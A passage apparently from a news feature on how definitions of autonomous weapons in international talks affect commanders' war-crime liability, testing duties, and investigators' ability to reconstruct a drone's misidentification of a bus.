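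The design-purpose test depends on what the manufacturer intended. If the rules covered only weapons designed to select targets without a person, a unit that modified a drone to do so could claim that no special duty of control applied. The unit commander's criminal liability would not change, because Article 30 concerns what the accused intended and knew.

None of the five tests changes the mental element of a war crime, since the crime of attacking civilians is the same with a rifle, a mine or a drone. But the control duties attached to a definition can make a conviction more likely. If the drone must be tested over similar roads and the commander must be given the results, the commander will find it hard to deny knowing the error rate. Moon A-young of the peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the September talks in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that removing the four terms leaves a weaker basis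 for finding out what went wrong after an accident. If the drone that hit the bus kept no record of its images and scores, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model misclassified the bus as a tank or someone had changed the drone's targets.
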